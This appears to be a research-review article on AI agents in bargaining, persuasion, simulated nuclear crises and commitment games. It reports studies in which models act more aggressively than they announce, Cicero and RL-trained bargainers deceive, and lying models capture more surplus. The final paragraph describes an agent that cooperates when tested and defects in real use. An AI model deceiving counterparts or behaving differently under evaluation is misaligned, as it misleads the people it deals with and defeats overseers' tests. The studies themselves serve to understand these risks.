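| Model | Share of surplus as buyer (%) | Share as seller (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 66.7 | 47.9 |
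| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 54.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60.2 | 27.3 |

Liang and Xu interpret this as evidence that a provider's bargaining style can outweigh capability. But "flagship" only means a company's best model, so Qwen3-Max might be the weaker model. Its 98.7 percent efficiency against copies of itself supports their interpretation, because it suggests that Qwen3-Max handles the contract as well as the others do. Gemini 3 Pro typically claimed 82 to 92 percent of the surplus in its first offer, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits.

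More reasoning effort shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations but left the split and the undiscounted surplus about the same. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from larger reasoning budgets. But in GENSTRAT's card games, more effort seemed to help. Extra calculation may help more where there is a best move to calculate than where the result depends on when the other side gives in.

### Opus and Haiku in a real marketplace

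Unlike the two studies above, which used invented goods, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used employees' own belongings, including snowboards, books and a broken folding bike. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would buy and sell and at what prices, and each person's agent got a budget of $100. The agents then traded in four parallel markets without consulting their owners. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. The employees carried out the deals from one all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

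| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The price effects are large relative to the median item price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for the bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better trading opportunities, because the deals were not randomly assigned.

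The price advantage comes from the gap in capability between the two agents. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimated effects on price add up to +$0.23, which is close to zero. The extra deals also look like a relative advantage. If Opus created two more deals for each person who had been using Haiku, an all-Opus market should have about 36 more deals than a mixed one. But the all-Opus market that led to real exchanges had 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199. One of those three was also all Opus, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Opus agents mostly made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

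The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. In such a small sample, a real preference for Opus of this size could easily fail to reach significance. The survey also showed the employees their results from all four markets. Ordinary customers lack that comparison, so someone who sells a bike for $38 will not usually find out that another agent could have got $65.

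Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the prompt had a large effect when it specified how much a delay would cost. Instructions may affect the price much more when they change what the agent is trying to maximise than when they change only its tone.

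### Knowing what the other side wants

A more capable agent might be expected to win by working out what the other side wants and using that knowledge. Agents do the first part well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each side had its own random priorities, and in some runs one or both sides saw a ranked list of the other's. By the middle of a negotiation, a buyer that had seen the seller's list identified the seller's main priorities in its written reasoning with more than 70 percent accuracy.

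An agent that used this knowledge well would give way on terms it cared little about and ask for something valuable in return. The results of 100 negotiations per condition show little of this. Utility runs from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal contract).

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
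| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. The seller's loss of 0.044 could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. The averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, the informed seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's stays at about 0.56, so the information didn't help either side.

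The agents' reasoning and offers at each turn show that sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, and usually got nothing in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The researchers then required both agents to name a concession and a demand before every offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent and didn't make the deals more efficient.

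The same paper includes a replication with DeepSeek R1, but both models date from 2025. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) suggests that the problem persists in newer ones. All 13 language models in that test captured less surplus when the conversation contained informative cues about the other side. For example, they conceded too much to a friendly counterpart. The test also separated the causes by giving the models the missing information. GPT-4o-mini barely improved when it learned the opponent's type, so its problem was acting on what it knew. Stronger models lost more from poor decisions under uncertainty. Models that reached a deal in at least 97 percent of negotiations captured between 52 and 69 percent of the surplus, so closing deals wasn't a sign of skill.

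Agents are also poor at adjusting to their bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models with bad alternatives and little time still opened with extreme prices, and models in a strong position often conceded more than those in a weak one.

This makes it less likely that the stronger models in the supply-chain study and Project Deal won by outreasoning their opponents. A simpler explanation is that they opened higher and conceded more slowly. Gemini 3 Pro claimed most of the surplus in its first offer, and GPT-5.2 held out longer. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and eventually sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. If this is the main source of the advantage, a weaker agent could copy much of it. Current results may then also underestimate how much future models will win. A seller that fully exploited its knowledge of the buyer's priorities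 would push the buyer close to walking away, and current measurements don't show how much a model that can do this would win.

### If every agent improves

The price advantage in Project Deal nearly disappears when both sides upgrade, and the same is partly true of GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5-mini. If only the buyer upgrades from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, its share of the captured surplus rises from 41.9 to 52.3 percent, but if both sides upgrade, it ends at 37.9 percent. Liang and Xu's figures imply that two copies of GPT-5-mini capture about 94 percent of the maximum surplus, and two copies of GPT-5.2 capture 98.2 percent. Out of every 100 units of possible surplus, the joint upgrade takes the seller from about 55 to 61 and the buyer from about 39 to 37. The buyer's loss is small and may be noise, but the seller appears to have kept all of the added surplus.

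Equally capable agents don't necessarily get equal shares. When each of the nine models bargained with its own copy, the buyer's share averaged 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max's share as the buyer was 91 percent. Models can acquire habits in training that favour one role, and improving their general ability doesn't necessarily remove those habits.

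Training can also reduce the combined welfare of both sides. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained bargaining agents with reinforcement learning to earn more, which made them stronger and less honest. When it trained the buyer and seller together, they reached an aggressive outcome that favoured the seller instead of a cooperative compromise, and total welfare was lower than before training. A developer who rewards an agent only for its own earnings may therefore make it better at bargaining without making it better at finding good deals.

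*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) offers the more hopeful hypothesis that if everyone gets better at both coercion and cooperation, the gains in coercion should largely cancel out while the gains in cooperation add up. Project Deal supports the first part, since the advantages of a better seller and a better buyer were almost equal. The rise in efficiency from 91.0 percent for baseline models to 98.9 percent for flagship models supports the second, but it leaves at most 1.1 percentage points for later generations to gain in this game. Further gains would have to come from harder negotiations or from faster agreement, where the flagships still do badly.

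People outside a negotiation can lose even if the agents in it do not. Handina and Mazumdar cite a 2023 paper by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which firms use prediction models to compete for the same users. If all the firms adopt larger models, the users can end up worse off. People who negotiate for themselves would face improving agents while their own skills stayed the same. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) already found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students.

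## Will AI agents outreason people in negotiation and conflict?

The prediction that AI agents will outreason people could mean that they think more steps ahead, that they get better results against people, or that their lead will keep growing. Each claim needs its own evidence. Current models can reason well past the one or two steps typical of people, at least when asked to. But this does not guarantee better results, since a player in the guessing game who thinks much further ahead than the crowd loses. Even if agents clearly beat people today, that would not be enough to predict how large their lead will be in a few years.

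### Models that expect too much of people

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five 2024 models on 16 classic guessing-game experiments, giving them the rules of each game and a description of its original players. In Nagel's version, the students' average guess was 36.73, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 17.76 and GPT-4o mini averaged 17.98.

If one of these models guessed 18 in a game with 17 such students, the target would be about 24. The model's guess would be about 6 too low, and a typical student's guess of 37 would be about 13 too high. But only the closest guess wins, and about a quarter of Nagel's players guessed near 22, which is closer to the target. The models never played against people, since the researchers compared their guesses with averages from old experiments, but HSE University's press article *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are,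 According to HSE Economists* describes them as playing "too smart" and losing.

The prompt may have caused some of the error. It told each model that its opponents belonged to the same group and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence, which encourages the model to assume that they reason as it does. The right guess also depends on the crowd. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* collects results from newspaper contests with thousands of entries. Readers of the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* guessed 25.47 on average, which made the target 17, so 18 would have been an excellent guess.

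The models still guessed too low when their opponents were experts. Audiences at game theory conferences had guessed 18.98 on average, which puts the target near 12, but GPT-4o guessed 5.90 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed 7.40.

The published version of the study used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that their average guesses in Nagel's game ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. The best guess against students is about 24, so the top of that range is nearly ideal, while 2.80 is about 20 too low, a bigger miss than the typical student's. The researchers also tested Meta's Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that larger ones guessed closer to zero. Against students, guessing lower improves a model's results until it reaches about 24 and worsens them after that.

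The same models missed a much easier solution in the two-player game. The lower number always wins because it is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 can never lose. The 2024 models guessed between 10 and 26 on average, except for Llama, which guessed about 45. Dolan reports that none of the newer models correctly explained why 0 is the safe choice.

People can misjudge machines too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) paid people to play the guessing game against two opponents and told them the opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. The subjects guessed lower than they did against other people, and more of them chose 0. Both models, early versions from 2023, had answered 50. Any guess below 50 beats two opponents who guess 50, so the mistake didn't make the subjects lose.

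### Bargaining with people for money

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests drawn from behavioural science, notes that most studies of strategic play pit language models against each other. In the most direct test against people, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 bargain with business-school students who had just finished a negotiation course. The students received course credit and entry into a $200 lottery. They bargained by web chat in an exercise about AI agents, so they presumably knew they were bargaining with an AI.

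In the first exercise, the student sold a property to GPT-5, with only the price to settle. Over 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus. In the previous section's example, that would mean a price of about 76 instead of 80. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat the students both on its own and with extra software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round.

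The second exercise was negotiating a job offer with several terms to trade against one another. The 40 students took 53.8 percent and GPT-5, with the extra software, took 46.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two results may differ because of the roles. GPT-5 was the buyer in every property sale, so its 60 percent includes any advantage that buyers have. Role alone made a large difference when Liang and Xu's models bargained with their own copies. In the job exercise, the students drew their roles at random and GPT-5's lead disappeared. But the students had also just had a lesson on trading one term against another, and the exercise was of a different kind. A clean test of price bargaining would have students play the buyer in some sales and the seller in others, and would include pairs of students for comparison.

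Zhu and colleagues do have such a comparison for another job negotiation, where they measured how much of the possible joint gain each pair created:

| Who negotiated with whom | Share of the maximum joint gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with GPT-5 | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | 92.4% |
| Students with students (23 pairs) | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% |

GPT-5's advantage here is statistically clear, as is Claude Opus 4.5's deficit, but GPT-5.2's advantage is not. With the extra software, no model did significantly worse than the students. These results measure how well models and students find good deals with a cooperative partner of their own kind, so they don't show which would get more in a mixed pair.

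*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also tested people and models separately. Its 216 human participants traded coloured chips in groups of three for real money, earning about $12 each on average, and groups of models then played the same games. People and models created about the same surplus. Models made cautious offers that the others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were rejected more often. A simpler program that estimated the other players' values and made aggressive offers earned more than the people or the models. It is unclear how a cautious model would do in a group with two demanding people.

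An agent's results may also depend on whether people know that they face a machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people took turns making offers. They offered less to an AI than to another person, but became more willing to accept an unfair offer from an AI when its earnings might go to a human. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) labeled some paid participants as AI although no AI took part, so any penalty comes from how people treat a supposed machine, not from how well it plays. An agent exactly as skilled as a person could therefore earn less than that person once its opponents know it is an AI.

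### Persuasion: the best evidence of an advantage over experts

Researchers have run much larger experiments on persuasion, which is one part of negotiating. A 2023 review of early studies found that AI was no more persuasive than people on average.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants each rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

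| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice, thousands of past conversations | 6.9 |
| Best performers among 1,154 online workers | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research and 7 of practice | 9.7 |
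| AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 |

The people had good reasons to try. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could be due to chance.

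The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted the shift in opinion (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The AI could get these results without modeling its audience better than a debater does. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that AI gets better results than experts, but only weak evidence that better reasoning is the cause.

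In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who chatted with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

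These results apply to negotiation only by analogy. A survey respondent who changes their mind about a policy loses nothing, whereas a seller who gives way on price loses money and knows that the other side wants this. That knowledge probably matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a UK experiment from July, found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators, who they say might do better than the people they tested.

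### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

The usual argument that machines will eventually dominate people in strategic dealings is based on AI results in games. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player poker in 2017. DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. That year, Meta's Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and then move at the same time. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) says the Diplomacy work showed both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive.

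These systems show that machines can beat people at games that involve hidden information and bluffing. They are weak evidence about general agents, because developers built each one for a single game with fixed rules, a clear score and unlimited practice. Libratus could not have played chess or negotiated the sale of a house. A poker program also knows every hand its opponent could hold and how likely each one is. A general agent dealing with a rival firm or government has no such list of what the other side might want, and has to form its own.

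### Simulated nuclear crises

The evidence on conflict between states comes from simulations. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

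| Model | Wins with no deadline | Wins under a deadline | Times it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 |

(The wins leave out games against a copy. In the last column, each such game counts twice, once for each side.)

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, including threats and alerts, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

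Claude's deception varied with the stakes. At low stakes, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At middle stakes, where nuclear use begins, it acted more aggressively than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time at every level.

Payne takes all this as evidence of sophisticated reasoning about opponents, and the models did often describe their rivals accurately. But the models' forecasts failed at decisive moments. In one game with a deadline, Claude was well ahead on the second-to-last turn and read GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats might hide a real attack, but predicted restraint anyway and lost.

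Several features of these games call for caution in drawing conclusions about real crises. Each model appeared only 14 times, so a single game changes its figures by 7 percentage points. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. The prompts required the models to assess their opponents and forecast their opponents' behavior, so the models didn't do this spontaneously. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so when Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its unpredictability was a strategic asset, it was partly repeating its instructions.

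The scoring may explain the lack of concessions. Every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war, so a model, unlike a government, had little reason to treat such a war as worse than losing.

Payne's games had no human players. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Greater aggression doesn't show that a model would beat the experts.

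In the book chapter *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, imagines rival governments that each let AI models guide how they compete. He had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in several scenarios, and concluded that strategy could become a contest of dozens of moves a day, too fast for leaders to follow. Even models that identified the risk of escalation could still escalate. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal. His argument depends more on the models' speed than on how well they reason, since people could lose control of such a contest even if the models reasoned no better than people do.

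### What reasoning can't supply

Suppose a seller who needs at least 60 can make one final offer, and knows only that the buyer's limit lies between 60 and 140, with every value equally likely. At a price *p*, the buyer accepts with probability (140 − *p*)/80, so the seller expects to gain (*p* − 60)(140 − *p*)/80. A careless seller who asks 80 expects to gain 15. The best price is 100, which gives an expected gain of 20, and further reasoning can't improve on it. A seller who knew the buyer's limit could ask for almost exactly that amount and gain about 40 on average. In this example, perfect reasoning adds 5 to the careless seller's expected gain, and knowing the buyer's limit adds about 20 more.

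An agent may get such facts by asking good questions or searching public records, and a patient agent that can read everything might do this better than a person. The car negotiations by Cosentino and colleagues showed that current models would still have to learn to use what they find.

Authority also limits what an agent can achieve by reasoning well. The models in Payne's games could launch a war in one turn, without having to persuade a cabinet, parliament or army. A company's agent can agree only to what the company will honour, and even a brilliant argument for a concession fails if the other negotiator has no power to grant it. This comparison is inferred from how institutions work, since none of these experiments varied an agent's authority.

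Winning a negotiation can damage trust, which depends on a record of kept promises. When Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with one another, a separate model judged each one's honesty and reputation. Models that lied more than their opponents typically took about two percentage points more of the surplus, and models with a better reputation than their opponents typically took about two points less. A bad reputation does no harm in a single negotiation between strangers, but a supplier who expects to meet the same buyer every year has more to lose, and so does a government.

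The persuasion results depended on the AI writing five times as much as a debater in a fraction of the time, and Mazarr's scenario depends on governments accepting an AI's pace. People can often refuse that pace by asking for a short summary, taking a night to think or insisting on a meeting. The slowed-down AI tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that refusing could remove much of the AI's advantage, at least where it comes from volume. But delay can also hurt the people who ask for it, as in any negotiation.

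### People with their own AI

People will sometimes negotiate with help from AI. Participants in *Choose Your Agent* (2026) bargained in groups across three games for $10 plus a bonus that averaged $4.50. Some could use an AI that advised them, coached them or bargained on their behalf. Those who could let the AI bargain for them gained the most. Yet 28 to 38 percent of those with access to an AI never used it to make an offer.

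If people with access to the tool gain 20 cents on average but a third of them never use it, those who do use it gain about 30 cents each, provided that access alone does nothing for the others. A forecast for a whole population should use the 20-cent figure, and a forecast for a company that makes its staff use the tool should use the 30-cent figure.

The debaters studied the AI for eight hours and barely improved, which also suggests that people may gain more from letting an AI act for them than from learning its methods. People who delegate are then exposed to differences in strength between models, and the owner of the weaker agent may not notice the loss, as in Project Deal. They also give up some control. Mazarr describes "cognitive surrender", in which people facing tiring and uncertain decisions hand their judgment to a model.

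Evidence from real markets is still scarce. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) registers a randomised trial of AI-assisted bargaining among buyers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. The trial should help show whether the benefit of AI assistance comes from better information or better tactics.

### Will the lead grow?

To measure whether AI's lead over people is growing, researchers would need several generations of models to bargain with similar people under the same rules. Zhu and colleagues tested only one model, GPT-5, against people. Hackenburg and colleagues used six models of different ages, but they designed their study to compare AI with people, not to fit a trend.

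The indirect evidence is mixed. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Hackenburg's 2025 work found that persuasion depended mainly on how many facts a model's messages contained, and less on the model's size. If so, persuasiveness may depend more on instructions and training than on scale. In the guessing game, larger Llama models guessed closer to zero, which does worse against an ordinary crowd once a guess is below 24. Liang and Xu conclude, from a version of their wholesale game with a higher resale price, that a more capable model does not necessarily get more for the buyer it represents.

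The size of the surplus also limits how far the lead can grow, and GPT-5 took 60 percent of the surplus in the property sale. When negotiators can trade terms, a better agent could enlarge the total, but pairs of GPT-5 agents already reach 96 percent of the maximum in one such negotiation.

On the other hand, people improve slowly while models change every few months, and the coaching experiment suggests that training people can't easily close a gap. A model's lead in a single conversation may also understate its overall effect, because one model can hold thousands of conversations at once. The lead over people therefore seems most likely to grow in tasks that reward speed, calculation or volume of argument. These experiments give no reason to expect the same where the outcome depends on a fact that only one side knows, or on whether the other side believes a promise.

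## What does deeper reasoning do to commitments, threats and exploitation?

An agent gains from a promise or a threat only if the other side believes it. One way to earn that belief is a commitment, a move that binds the agent to a later action and that others can see before they choose. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. An agent that has limited its own options can therefore do better than an opponent that reasons well and keeps every option open.

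### The driver without a steering wheel

The standard example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The table gives the row driver's payoff first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Suppose one driver throws their steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it. The other driver can now swerve and get 1, or crash and get 0. A driver known to best-respond will swerve, so the driver without a wheel gets 4. Better reasoning doesn't help the driver who still has a wheel, because swerving is already their best response.

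That driver could still threaten to go straight. But once the other driver has committed, carrying out the threat would lower the threatening driver's payoff by 1, and the committed driver knows this. Threats in Payne's simulated nuclear crises had a similar weakness because announcements were not binding.

Commitment also works in the price negotiation from an earlier section, where the seller accepts no less than 60 and the buyer can pay up to 100. If the buyer's agent has no authority to go above 65 and the seller knows this, a best-responding seller takes 65 and gains only 5 of the 40 available. Limited authority stops an agent from closing some deals but can get it better terms in others. If the seller's agent also has a fixed minimum, of 95, there is no deal. An agent that commits also has to do its thinking early, when it knows less, so the buyer may misjudge the seller and set the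 limit at 55, which also prevents a deal.

### When both drivers can commit

Now suppose both drivers decide, without seeing each other's choice, whether to throw out the wheel, and that both swerve if neither throws it out. If only one commits, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they crash. These are the same four outcomes as before, with "commit" in place of "go straight".

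If the other driver commits with probability *q*, committing has an average payoff of 4(1 − *q*), and not committing has an average payoff of 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*. These are equal at *q* = 1/2. In the equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each commits half the time, they crash a quarter of the time, and each has an average payoff of (3 + 4 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. The conflict remains, but it now arises earlier, when the drivers choose whether to commit.

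In two other equilibria, one driver commits and the other doesn't, but nothing in the game determines which. Even if one of them always committed first, with each equally likely to be first, they would average 2.5. Both would do better if neither could commit, since each would then get 3 under the same assumption. More reasoning doesn't remove the problem, because the equilibrium already assumes that both drivers reason perfectly.

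### The commitment-race argument

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap with far more at stake. He was writing about "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, even extortion, unless it expects that doing so will invite more threats. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control the other, so each agent wants to commit as early as possible.

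Which agent commits first depends on what the agents know, not on when they act. An agent that works out its opponent's commitment before making its own is like a driver in a game of Chicken who sees the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window. Thinking hard about the opponent can therefore be a disadvantage. Kokotajlo worries that this will push agents to commit before they have thought carefully about what they are committing to.

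He gives the example of two AI systems that each decide to punish bullying severely. One counts asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

The two standards can differ by a lot. Suppose agents A and B are dividing 100 units, but A can't use more than 60. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, because that split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 37.5 and B 62.5, because each then has 62.5 percent of its maximum. If A insists on 50 and B on 62.5, their demands add up to 112.5, and they are bound to fight even though each believes it is asking only for what is fair.

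### Replies to the argument

One objection is that capable agents would foresee the disaster and make better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that an agent that commits early gets the benefit itself, while all the agents share the benefit of waiting and learning more. Another is that serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that software can bind itself by changing its code, that AI threats may be easier to believe and harder to retaliate against, and that reputation may restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. He also points out that people do fight, especially where no authority can stop them.

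Changing code isn't enough to make a commitment, because the other side also has to see the change and trust that nobody will reverse it. Inspecting the billions of numbers that make up one of today's language models doesn't reveal what it will do in a given negotiation. A commitment race is therefore more plausible among future agents that can prove how they will behave. Kokotajlo describes his claims as "weakly held" and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

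A more direct reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, appeared in April 2025. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The reply argued that an agent can avoid being influenced by the other side's commitments if it doesn't simulate the other side until it has made its own. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. In Chicken, at least, two drivers who both follow this advice are back to committing without seeing each other's commitments, and they crash a quarter of the time. The author still thought the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

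A graded punishment shows how that could work. Suppose B asks for 62.5 units and A, who thinks 50 is fair, accepts 80 percent of the time. B then gets 62.5 × 0.8 = 50 on average, so B gains nothing by asking for more than A thinks is fair. If A accepts slightly less often, B loses by asking. At 80 percent, A averages 30 and one negotiation in five fails, which is much better than a war over a disagreement of 12.5 units. But the rule again depends on commitment, because A gives up 37.5 units each time it refuses, and B has to believe that A will refuse anyway.

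The optimistic replies also assume that an agent becomes wise before it commits to anything. But its developers may commit it earlier, for example by training it always to retaliate or never to concede.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Conditional commitments can also support cooperation. The idea goes back to a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. In his model, each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends this work and checks it with a computer proof system.

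In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so two rational players get 1 each. But if the players submit programs to play for them, both can submit CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Both then get 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects against it and that player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

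CliqueBot is fragile because renaming one variable in the other program makes it defect. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") is sturdier. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

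When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end. A 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell showed that the two programs cooperate if the allowed proof length is large enough. The argument relies on Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. DupocBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of this, so the condition holds, the proof exists, and both programs find it.

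What a program does when its proof search fails matters a great deal. CupodBot is the mirror image of DupocBot, and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by proving that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, so they must make opposite choices. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0, even though both programs search equally far.

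Readable code can also support a good outcome in Chicken. If both drivers submit a program that swerves against an exact copy of itself and otherwise goes straight, each gets 3, and a driver who switches to another program gets at most 1. But "always go straight" against "always swerve" is also an equilibrium, and the drivers crash if one submits "always go straight" and the other submits the conditional program. They submit their programs at the same time, so they still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

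All this depends on how much the programs can verify. Duclaux and colleagues study players whose programs receive only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can always change what its program does without the other side noticing, the only possible outcomes are those of ordinary equilibria in the original game (leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise). In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, if one side can only test the other's agent on sample questions, an agent that can tell the test from the real interaction can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. A smarter tester doesn't help if its tests never resemble the real interaction.

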